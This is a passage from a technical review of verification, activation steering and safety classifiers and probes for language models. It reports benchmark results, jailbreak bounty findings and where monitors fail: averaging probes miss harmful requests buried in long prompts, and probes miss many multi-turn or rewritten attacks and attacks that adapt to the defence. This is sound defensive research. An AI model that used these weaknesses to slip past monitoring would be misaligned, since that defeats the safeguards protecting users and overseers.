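| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after slight changes to an image | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to selected pixels | 17 | 1 | 0 |

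The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG16 problems start from one photograph and let between one and all 150,528 of its input values vary slightly. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet 75 of their 200 problems were not solved within the limit of 100 seconds per problem. The benchmark's designers had removed the easiest cases, but transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

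Verifiers can also be wrong. One benchmark in 2025 contained only false properties, with counterexamples that were hard to find. The α,β-CROWN team designed it, and their tool found all 50 counterexamples. Two competitors, NeuralSAT and CORA, reported proofs for 12 and 18 of these false properties. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every tool to output a proof that another program can check, which would bring neural network verification closer to the standard of theorem provers.

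### Learned barriers

The conditions of a learned control barrier function (CBF) have to hold throughout the safe set, so checking small neighbourhoods around test cases is not enough. The learned certificates in the table come from the cersyve benchmark, which requires proof for a whole bounded state space. A tool has to show that the certificate approves only states that obey the safety constraint, and that a machine in an approved state moves to another approved state. The benchmark merges the certificate, the control policy and the physical model into a single network, so an ordinary verifier can check all three together.

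Each control task has two certificates, one as first trained and one that the designers fine-tuned. Half of the certificates were proved and half were refuted, which may mean that fine-tuning repaired all six. The refuted certificates also show that a certificate can do well in training and still fail somewhere, which is why verification matters here.

These certificates cover systems with two to six state variables. The quadrotor benchmark also has six, and its physical model is itself a small neural network trained to imitate the quadrotor's motion. The 68 proofs hold for that model and can't be extended to the aircraft until someone bounds the model's error.

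BarrierSteer's barriers have 23.6 million weights, far beyond this scale. In Qwen2-1.5B, each hidden state they evaluate has 1,536 numbers. Halving a six-dimensional box along every dimension gives 64 pieces to check. With 1,536 dimensions, the number of pieces has 463 digits. A verifier would not have to cut along every dimension, but it would need some structure in the barriers that makes most cuts unnecessary.

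### Checking a set of states instead of one

Even a verified barrier function can classify a dangerous state as safe if the sensors' estimate is slightly off, because the function may be positive at the estimated state and negative at the true one.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, apply bound propagation to this problem while the robot is running. Their simulated quadrotor carries a load on a rod through a gate 1.2 metres wide and high. A neural network compresses the 16 state variables into 8 numbers, and three linear certificates judge vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the load's swing from these numbers. The filter starts with a box around the estimated state, for example 0.05 metres either way in each position, and carries it through the network as a zonotope, a shape with a centre $c$ and a list of directions $g_j$ in which it extends. A linear certificate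 $w^\top z+b$ then has an exact minimum over the shape:

$$h_{\min}=w^\top c+b-\sum_j |w^\top g_j|$$

If the certificate is 0.05 at the centre and the sum is 0.07, about its average for vertical clearance, the worst case is −0.02. A filter that checks only the centre would classify the quadrotor as safe.

Over 3,324 certificate evaluations, checking only the set's centre (the point test) gave "safe" in 48.5% of cases, while checking the whole set gave it in 44.4%. Wu and colleagues call the difference, 135 evaluations or 4.1%, blind spots in which the point test falsely certifies safety. In these cases, the point test approved an estimate although the calculated set included values below zero. The quadrotor wasn't necessarily in danger all 135 times, because the true state may have been elsewhere in the set and the set itself is slightly too large.

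The controller that checked sets flew through the gate in all five test scenarios, while the one that checked points did so in only one. Subtracting a fixed margin of 0.031 from every certificate raised the point-based controller's score to two. That margin was too small for vertical clearance and about five times larger than necessary for swing. The scores are only rough evidence, because there were just five runs and the point-based controller failed the scenario rated easiest but passed a harder one. Even with the extra computation for checking sets, a full control step took 0.92 of the 20 milliseconds available.

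The bounds on the compression network are sound, but the filter also relies on a learned linear model to predict how the 8 numbers will change. In validation, its predictions were off by as much as 2.46. With that error, the theorem's safety margins are −2.33, −1.48 and −0.67, but they must be at least zero for the guarantee to carry over to the quadrotor. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the improvement as empirical and leave formal certification of the full system to future work.

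### Transformers

Attention layers, which let a transformer combine information from different words, multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Such products are difficult to bound with linear functions because the graph of a product is a curved surface. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $qk\le q$ and $qk\le k$ are both valid upper bounds. At $q=0.9$ and $k=0.1$, the product is 0.09, while the first bound gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

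An earlier method always used the same bound of the two. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the mixture $(1-\alpha)q+\alpha k$, which is valid for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The paper's tool adjusts $\alpha$ separately for each product by gradient descent until the bounds are tight enough to prove the property or time runs out.

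The tests used ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight had one to six layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. The goal was to prove that the label stays the same when the vector for one word moves by up to a distance $\varepsilon$. Across 1,400 tasks, the new method usually proved this for a larger $\varepsilon$ than the earlier one, up to 3.6 times larger for six-layer models. This is real progress, but it is still far from proving anything about what a chatbot will write.

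*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verifies circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one task. In a transformer with about 8,000 weights, Somani verified circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket, for all 128 possible inputs to each task. This approach failed at the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 12 layers. A quotation-mark circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts, and a bracket circuit was right on all of them only if it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

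Somani therefore rebuilt the model to make it easier to verify. The new version has simpler attention and activation functions and no normalization layers, and a short symbolic program decides where the crucial attention head looks. The resulting circuit has three connections. Over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, Somani proved four properties:

- The circuit always chooses the same quotation mark, single or double, as a reference program.
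- Changes to the text that shouldn't matter don't change its choice.
- Removing any of the three connections makes it wrong on some prompts.
- Changing every number in its final hidden state by up to 0.01 leaves the choice the same.

The checks took 67 seconds. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check the first property but not the last, which covers infinitely many hidden states.

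The proofs cover only the rebuilt circuit on the listed prompts, and Somani found a counterexample outside the list. They also don't establish what the rest of the model does. The original model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly after the two attention heads first selected for the task were disabled, so it had another way to do the task. The model could bypass an edit to a verified circuit in the same way.

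### What a proof about a steered model would take

Somani explicitly does not claim to verify a language model end to end. The steering methods LiSeCo, SaP and BarrierSteer also have no machine-checked proof about the finished text.

Such a proof would have to start from all the hidden states the edit can produce. Since each LiSeCo probe limits only one direction, bound propagation would start with infinite ranges. Engineers could add limits in every direction, but a region large enough for ordinary conversation would probably give useless bounds after a few layers. Steering also requires nearly the opposite of the robustness property that Somani proved, which is that small edits to a hidden state do not change the output. A steering proof has to show that the edit changes the output in the right way on every prompt.

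### Writing down the property

Even with better tools, a proof would need a formally stated property. "The robot stays at least half a metre from the wall" can be written as $d\ge0.5$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall in metres, but nobody has a formula that defines harmful text.

The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP illustrate the usual substitute. Their training data include questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The benchmark's designers generated variations of a sentence that kept its meaning, some with a language model, and used another network to turn each into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing these points. The property to verify is that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly.

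A proof of this covers infinitely many points, but some may not correspond to any sentence, and a rephrasing that the designers didn't generate may lie outside the box. The proof also does not cover the networks that generated the variations and turned them into numbers. The results are still useful because the 647 refuted properties reveal gaps in a classifier that someone might otherwise have used as a filter.

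Robots face the same problem when their input is an image, because no formula describes every photograph of a car 20 metres ahead. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, one neural network generates such pictures from a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and verification tools check whether a second network estimates the distance correctly. In 2025 the best tools proved 9 of the 21 properties and refuted the other 12. The proofs cover only the generated pictures, and a real camera may produce others.

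Steering and output filters both have to rely on a learned classifier when the goal is to prevent harm in general. But some useful rules about text are exact. For example, a program can check that a reply contains no password from a given list, or that a command deletes files only in one folder. An output filter can enforce such a rule with a few lines of code that a theorem prover can verify, whatever model wrote the text. Proving that a steering vector enforces the same rule would require verifying the remaining 2.4 billion weights.

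## Experiments that steer the activations of language models

Nobody has proved what a steered language model will write, so the evidence for steering comes from experiments that score the model's text. A model that refuses every request or writes gibberish will also produce few harmful replies, so experiments need to count refusals of harmless requests and check that the model keeps its abilities. If steering is meant to stop attackers, some of the test attacks should be designed against the steered model, because real attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working.

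### From allowed hidden states to allowed text

LiSeCo projects each hidden state onto the region that a linear probe allows. In *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024) scored the hidden states and the text separately in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They trained one set of probes for toxicity and another for negative sentiment, each on about 24,000 texts. For each property, they gave the models the first ten words of 1,000 texts to continue. Without steering, about 300 of the 1,000 continuations were toxic or negative.

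Cheng and colleagues then set targets for the probe's score, from about 1% to about 99%. The steered hidden states always landed in the target range, as the theorem guarantees. Lower targets steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative continuations in all three models, but some remained even at a target of about 1%. The researchers see this gap between controlling hidden states and controlling text as a weakness of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. A concept may be detectable along one direction even though steering along that direction doesn't fully control it.

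The test conditions were favourable because the prompts came from the same collections as the probes' training examples and nobody was trying to provoke toxic text. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity and a little over 80% for sentiment, yet sentiment was easier to control. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because their sentiment labels were spread across the range from 0 to 1, while the toxicity labels were concentrated at the ends, so the probe learned little about the values in between.

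The number of layers edited also mattered. Steering English prompts towards Spanish by editing a single layer gave an average probability of Spanish between 0.40 and 0.78, depending on the model and the layer. Editing the last two thirds of the layers raised this to between 0.92 and 0.99. Editing all of them worked about as well, but on Mistral it raised the text's perplexity from 12 to 42. Perplexity is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, so a jump like this usually means the writing has become odd.

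### Familiar attacks on new requests

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer, which uses learned barriers to correct hidden states, against jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a harmful reply that a model's safety training would normally prevent. They took 400 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark, trained the barriers on 320 and tested them on the other 80. Nine types of attack appeared in both training and testing, so this static test shows whether the barriers work on new requests that use types of attack they were trained on. They used a tenth attack only for testing. It was adaptive, meaning that it searched for prompts that work while the defence is running.

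The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. SaP is the older method that moves hidden states towards a learned polytope.

| Model | Static: unsteered | Static: SaP | Static: BarrierSteer | Adaptive: unsteered | Adaptive: SaP | Adaptive: BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 67 | 53 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 76 | 1.6 |
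| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 63 | 25 |

BarrierSteer almost eliminated the static attacks. SaP helped on three models but not on Llama 2, and it barely affected the adaptive attack on any of them. BarrierSteer's developers ran the SaP tests and might have tuned it badly, but when they varied its steering strength twentyfold on Gemma, its result against the static attacks stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%. They also say that earlier evaluations of SaP included some behaviours from its training data, which would have inflated its results.

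The static averages obscure a bad run. Against Ministral, one of the nine attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.5. This is possible only if the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time in one run and never in the other four. Someone who deploys BarrierSteer gets one set of barriers, not the average of five, and would want to test that set.

### Attacks on the steered model

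The results against adaptive attacks are much less uniform. On Llama 2, steering cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 1.6%. On Gemma, the rate with steering was still 53%, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs.

Even that figure for Gemma may be too favorable to steering. Tran and colleagues write that they used a steering strength of 0.01 for the main results, but in their own tests of different strengths, only the Qwen figures match that setting, while the other three rows match a strength of 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time on Ministral and 73% on Gemma, which is slightly higher than Gemma's rate without steering.

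Steering Gemma more strongly doesn't help either. Across seven strengths from 0.001 to 1.0, the attack's success rate varied between 53% and 73% with no clear trend, and was lowest at 0.1. Tran and colleagues also report two results for Gemma at a strength of 0.2 with otherwise identical settings, and the attack's success rate was 64% in one and 54% in the other. Results this noisy do not show that steering protects Gemma from an attacker who adapts.

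On Llama 2, a far simpler defence blocked attacks almost as well as BarrierSteer. It added a short reminder to the prompt, telling the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content. With the reminder, the adaptive attack succeeded 2% of the time and the static attacks 3.2%. But the model also refused 68% of harmless requests, up from 42%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell by more than half. BarrierSteer left both figures almost unchanged, which is its main advantage over the reminder on this model.

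### What stronger steering costs

The side effects were mostly small at the settings used for the main results. Tran and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, using 250 harmless prompts that a model should answer. The over-refusal rate rose by at most four percentage points on any model. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points.

Stronger steering is another matter. These are the results for Qwen2 1.5B, in percent. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems.

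| Strength | Static attacks | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 69.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

At a strength of 0.001, the static attacks had almost stopped working, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time. An experiment with only static attacks would have made this weakest setting look like the best one. The adaptive attack's success rate falls below 5% only at settings where the model also refuses about 70% of harmless prompts. At full strength, accuracy on MMLU also drops from 56% to 38%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model loses more than half of its accuracy above chance.

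Qwen's GSM8K score had already dropped by half at the recommended strength of 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with Tran and colleagues' summary that steering preserves the model's abilities. The strength of the edit is probably not the reason, because the score was just as low at a tenth of that strength, and SaP and two simpler steering methods lowered it to about the same level. On the other three models, BarrierSteer changed the GSM8K score by less than two points in the main results. The way Tran and colleagues ran the edited Qwen models may have caused the drop, but we can't tell from the published numbers.

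Models also differ in how much steering they tolerate. Llama 2 at full strength refused 49% of harmless prompts, compared with 42% unsteered, and lost only two points on MMLU. Ministral performed acceptably at a strength of 0.1, but at 0.2 its over-refusal rose from 21% to 68% and its GSM8K score dropped from 63% to 10%. Tran and colleagues note that operators can change the strength at any time without retraining, and they propose future work on having the system adjust it to the situation. For now, operators have to find the right strength for each model, and the usable range on Ministral is narrow.

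### Editing only when needed

Results on Gemma illustrate the objection that simple steering pushes every text in the same way. Directional ablation removes the part of each hidden state that lies along the line between the average safe and average unsafe states. On Gemma, it cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 32%, lower than with BarrierSteer, but raised over-refusal from 28% to 43% and reduced GSM8K accuracy from 74% to 50%.

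The usual reply is conditional steering, which first checks whether a hidden state looks unsafe. Tran and colleagues tried this on Gemma by using BarrierSteer's barriers as an alarm and applying a fixed edit only when the alarm went off:

| Edit | Static attacks, always on (%) | Static attacks, only on alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | 19.0 | 18.2 |
| Directional ablation | 13.6 | 12.5 |
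| BarrierSteer | – | 0.0 |

The alarm made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. Tran and colleagues conclude that BarrierSteer works because it computes a suitable correction for each hidden state, and the comparison supports this. However, conditional steering is meant to spare harmless text, and they report neither over-refusal nor test scores for the conditional versions, so their experiment doesn't answer the main objection to simple steering.

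Experiments with LiSeCo give better evidence on this question. Cheng and colleagues looked separately at prompts that the models continued safely without steering. LiSeCo usually doesn't intervene on such text, and the continuations stayed about as safe and natural as they were without it. Activation addition and an instruction to avoid harmful content both made the text less natural. AcT, which applies a learned shift to every hidden state, did so to a lesser extent.

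The comparison with activation addition is somewhat unfair, though. Cheng and colleagues chose a strength of 1 as its best setting, even though they had found that it produced strings of repeated words at strengths of 1 and above. Still, LiSeCo's advantage on harmless text makes sense regardless of this comparison, because LiSeCo can't do any damage when it makes no edit.

### Steering before the harm appears

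A reply may be on course to become harmful long before it contains a harmful word. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) try to detect this early with the value function that engineers use to find safe sets for robots. They replace the robot's distance to a wall with a score that is positive while the text so far is acceptable and negative once it is not. The value $V$ of a hidden state is the lowest score that the reply will reach from that point on.

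Suppose a reply's scores over four tokens are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The first token's score is 0.4, but its value is −0.2, so a monitor with access to $V$ would raise the alarm at that token. The later scores aren't available at runtime, so Karnik and Bansal train a neural network to predict $V$ from the current hidden state. Their method, BRT-Align, does nothing while the predicted value is above a threshold. When the value falls below the threshold, the method tries small changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the highest predicted value.

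They trained the predictor in two ways. One version learns to predict the worst score reached during the reply, while the other learns to predict only the score of the finished reply. If the scores run 0.4, −0.2, 0.3, the first version should flag the reply and the second should let it pass. BarrierSteer's training resembles the second version, since every token gets the label of the whole reply. Its barriers may therefore also learn to predict harm, although Tran and colleagues don't describe them as forecasts.

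Karnik and Bansal tested five models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. Both versions of their method detected unsafe replies more accurately than SaP and RE-Control, an earlier method that also learns a value function. Steering made replies substantially safer while keeping them varied and relevant to the prompt, and it slowed the models much less than the earlier methods did.

The safety scores in these results come from a classifier for offensive language, built on a model trained on about 58 million tweets, so they measure only a narrow kind of safety. The classifier could rate polite instructions for something dangerous as safe and a rude but harmless joke as unsafe. The safety rate also covers only prompts that led to an unsafe reply without steering, so it doesn't measure how often steering makes a good reply worse. The benchmarks included no attacks that adapted to the defence. Tran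 and colleagues mention BRT-Align but did not compare their method with it, so it is unclear which works better.

The predictions also assume that the model always picks its most likely next token. Chatbots often choose at random among likely tokens, so one hidden state can lead to both safe and unsafe replies. A single worst score then no longer describes what will happen, and a designer would have to decide how much risk to accept.

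### Barriers for 14 kinds of harm

BarrierSteer could let operators add a barrier for a new kind of harm without retraining the others. To test this, Tran and colleagues trained 14 separate barriers on Qwen2 1.5B, each for one category such as cyberattacks, private information or violence. They tried 1,120 new prompts, 80 from each category. Without steering, 22.8% of the replies were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 merged reduced it to 0.86%, or about ten replies.

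Even the least effective single barrier, which was trained on toxic language, reduced the overall rate of harm to 6.6%. If each barrier had stopped harm only in its own category, the rate would have stayed at about 21%. Perhaps the network represents many kinds of harm in a similar way, so that a barrier trained on one also stops others. If so, barriers could also help against hazards that nobody anticipated.

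But the model may have given few harmful replies, whatever the category, because it refused most requests. Tran and colleagues ran this experiment at a strength of 1.0, the setting at which the same model refused 77% of harmless prompts in the jailbreak experiments. They report no refusal rates or test scores for the 14 barriers.

The 0.86% adds to this suspicion because it comes from a very strict merged barrier, with the merging formula's constant $\kappa$ at only 0.01. With $\kappa$ at 2 or higher, the merged barrier follows the individual ones more closely, and between 7.6% and 9.0% of replies were harmful, which is worse than an average single barrier. In a separate test on Gemma with only four barriers, lowering $\kappa$ from 100 to 1 cut the MMLU score from 71% to 44%. The merged barrier's best results came from values far below 1, so they may owe a good deal to sheer strictness.

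The neural barriers probably don't reduce harmful replies only by disrupting the model. When Tran and colleagues replaced them with linear probes and kept all other settings the same, the share of harmful replies rose from 0.86% to 2.9%. The shape of the barriers evidently matters, although this difference could also partly arise because the two versions disrupt the model to different degrees. Running XSTest and MMLU on the merged system would do much to separate these explanations.

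### One classifier for training and testing

Each of the three groups used one classifier both to label its training data and to score the steered text. In BarrierSteer, the HarmBench classifier labelled the replies used to train the barriers, and was later used to judge whether an attack had succeeded. If the classifier misses some kind of harm, the barriers are trained to treat that harm as safe, and the test counts it as a success for the defence. Cheng and colleagues used the same classifier for both purposes deliberately, because LiSeCo's guarantee is relative to whatever scoring function the designer chooses. This is a sensible way to test the guarantee, but it doesn't reliably show whether people would consider the text harmless. That would require a second judge that played no part in training.

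Tran and colleagues did not compare BarrierSteer with any defence that checks the finished reply. An obvious one would run the HarmBench classifier on each reply and withhold whatever it flags. On the static test, this filter would score 0% on every model because the same classifier would also be the judge. That result would be meaningless, so a fair comparison between steering and filtering needs a judge that is independent of the filter.

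BarrierSteer's barriers could also serve as a filter. On Gemma, steering reduced the success rate of all nine static attacks to 0%. The method edits a hidden state only when a barrier classifies it as unsafe, and Tran and colleagues had the model always pick its most likely next token, so an attempt that triggered no barrier would have produced the same harmful reply as before. Every attempt that succeeded on the unsteered model must therefore have triggered a barrier, and withholding the reply whenever that happened would also have reduced the success rate to 0%.

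Steering might still be the better choice if the barriers often react to harmless requests, because a false alarm leads to a small correction that the user may not notice, whereas a filter would block the answer. This is probably the strongest practical argument for BarrierSteer over a simple block. It would be easy to test by counting how often the barriers react to the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, but Tran and colleagues don't report that number.

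Tran and colleagues object to classifiers that read the text because running a second model takes extra computation. BarrierSteer adds little delay. It increased the time Qwen needed to answer a set of harmful requests from 35 to 39 seconds, while SaP increased it to 102. The HarmBench classifier has 13 billion weights, almost nine times as many as Qwen2 1.5B. But a classifier can read a finished reply in one pass, while the model needs a separate pass for every token it writes, so the classifier may add less delay than one would expect from its size. Tran and colleagues did not measure this delay.

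## Experiments that block or replace what language models produce

A safety mechanism can read hidden states and still act only on outputs. For example, a probe that reads hidden states and blocks replies is more like a text filter than steering, because it doesn't change the model's computation and only controls whether the reply is sent.

The hidden states can also come from a text classifier separate from the model that writes the reply, since such classifiers are usually neural networks too. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained probes on the hidden states of three off-the-shelf safety classifiers. The probes estimate whether a verdict conflicts with the operator's policy, and the system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. On two datasets, this caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed. The share of harmless content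 blocked fell in three of the six combinations of classifier and dataset and rose by up to seven percentage points in the other three.

### Anthropic's exchange classifier

Anthropic guards its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, language models trained to recognize content forbidden by a written set of rules. The rules in these experiments concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Some replies look harmless without the prompt, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It reads the prompt, then checks the reply in that context, in batches of tokens, while the model is still writing.

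Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, so that no classifier could outperform the others just by flagging more. For 100,000 conversations, the threshold would be just below the hundredth-highest score.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the next version was a cascade, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier can err on the side of flagging, because a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing time.

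### A probe as the first stage

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe that reads the hidden states from every layer of the guarded model. For a model with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training such a probe is awkward because each exchange has one label, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless sentence and only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%, because half the examples with that opening are labeled harmful.

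Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's error in proportion to $e^{z}$, where $z$ is the probe's score before it becomes a probability. If the opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 3, the later passage gets about 1,100 ($e^7$) times as much weight, so training hardly changes the opening's score. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes any high score, which is appropriate because a single false alarm stops the reply. The probe also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word can't trigger an alarm.

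The probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers. It did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights of this average on the same data they used to test it, but equal weights did nearly as well, so the tuning can't explain much of the gain.

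In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The score for those exchanges is

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.7, so the classifier can outvote a mildly worried probe.

### What the attackers found

Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions in a set. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

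| System | Guarded model | Running cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

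There is strong evidence that the final system uses much less compute, although part of the saving comes from newer models and better engineering. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker because so few vulnerabilities were found. If it were as vulnerable as the old pair, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attempts also weren't independent, and the bounties and questions changed between rounds.

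Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of trying. Nobody found one for the two-stage cascade during its bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system may have similar weaknesses that the bounty hunters missed.

The 0.05% in the last row comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. That is one flagged exchange in 2,000, and some of those flags may have been correct. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. The final system compares less favorably with the exchange classifier and the cascade in the table, which both flagged less traffic.

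### What broke the probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The probes read only the user's input, and most were trained only on short prompts. The tests also included prompts of around 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request sat among ordinary computer code.

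The standard designs failed on the long prompts. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, because in a long prompt the other tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9997 and the probe misses it.

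An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still averages over the whole prompt, and it missed 88% of the long attacks. Taking the highest score instead of an average solves the dilution problem, but among 900,000 harmless tokens a few will score high by accident. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. A harmful passage can dominate a window's average however long the prompt is, but a single odd token usually can't. This design reduced the miss rate on long attacks to 3% without any long training examples. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

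| Classifier (figures in %) | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, long training | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Window probe (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
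| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The last two columns show weaknesses that the new design did not fix. The selected probe missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful aim emerges only over several messages, and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked to judge each prompt, missed about half as many of each type. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

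As in Anthropic's experiments, a cascade gave the best results. It uses the probe's score when that score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a system can miss many attacks and still have a low overall error.

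These findings informed probes that Google has put into user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues give no figures from that deployment, such as how often the probes raise an alarm or how many of those alarms are correct. The deployment therefore shows that a large company finds probes practical, but it provides little evidence of how well they work.

### Probes and language models side by side

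An earlier comparison found a clearer advantage for language models over probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each detected conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes read layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B and were trained on artificial conversations, while most of the test conversations were real. With thresholds that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model detected 55%.

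| Task | Harmless items flagged | Missed by the probe | Missed by the language model | Cost of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons attacks (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.1% | About 1.4% | Slightly fewer | About 1/21,000 of a small classifier |
| Short cyberattack requests (Kramár and colleagues) | Probe 0.7%, model 0.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% | Less than 1/10,000 |
| High-stakes conversations (McKenzie and colleagues) | 1% | 57% | 45% | About 1/1,000,000 |

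The rows can't be ranked because each uses different harmful and harmless items. "High stakes" is also less clearly defined than "a request for a weapon", and another language model, GPT-4o, labeled the items for the high-stakes task.

Within each row, the probe does about as well as a good language model or somewhat worse, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Only someone who runs the guarded model can reuse its hidden states, and each new model needs a new probe. A text classifier can guard any model, including one whose weights are secret.

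A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for a monitor that blocks replies on its own. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes. Among 100,000 conversations, the probe would detect 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and raise 999 false alarms, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The probe is much more useful as the first stage of a cascade. Users can also easily trigger some of its errors by accident. It rated a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency".

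The probe itself can do the extra computation, without a separate language model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with a linear probe and, if the score is unclear, adds terms that multiply numbers in the hidden state together. For some kinds of harmful prompt, this improved accuracy over the linear probe by up to 10%.

### A barrier test for each token

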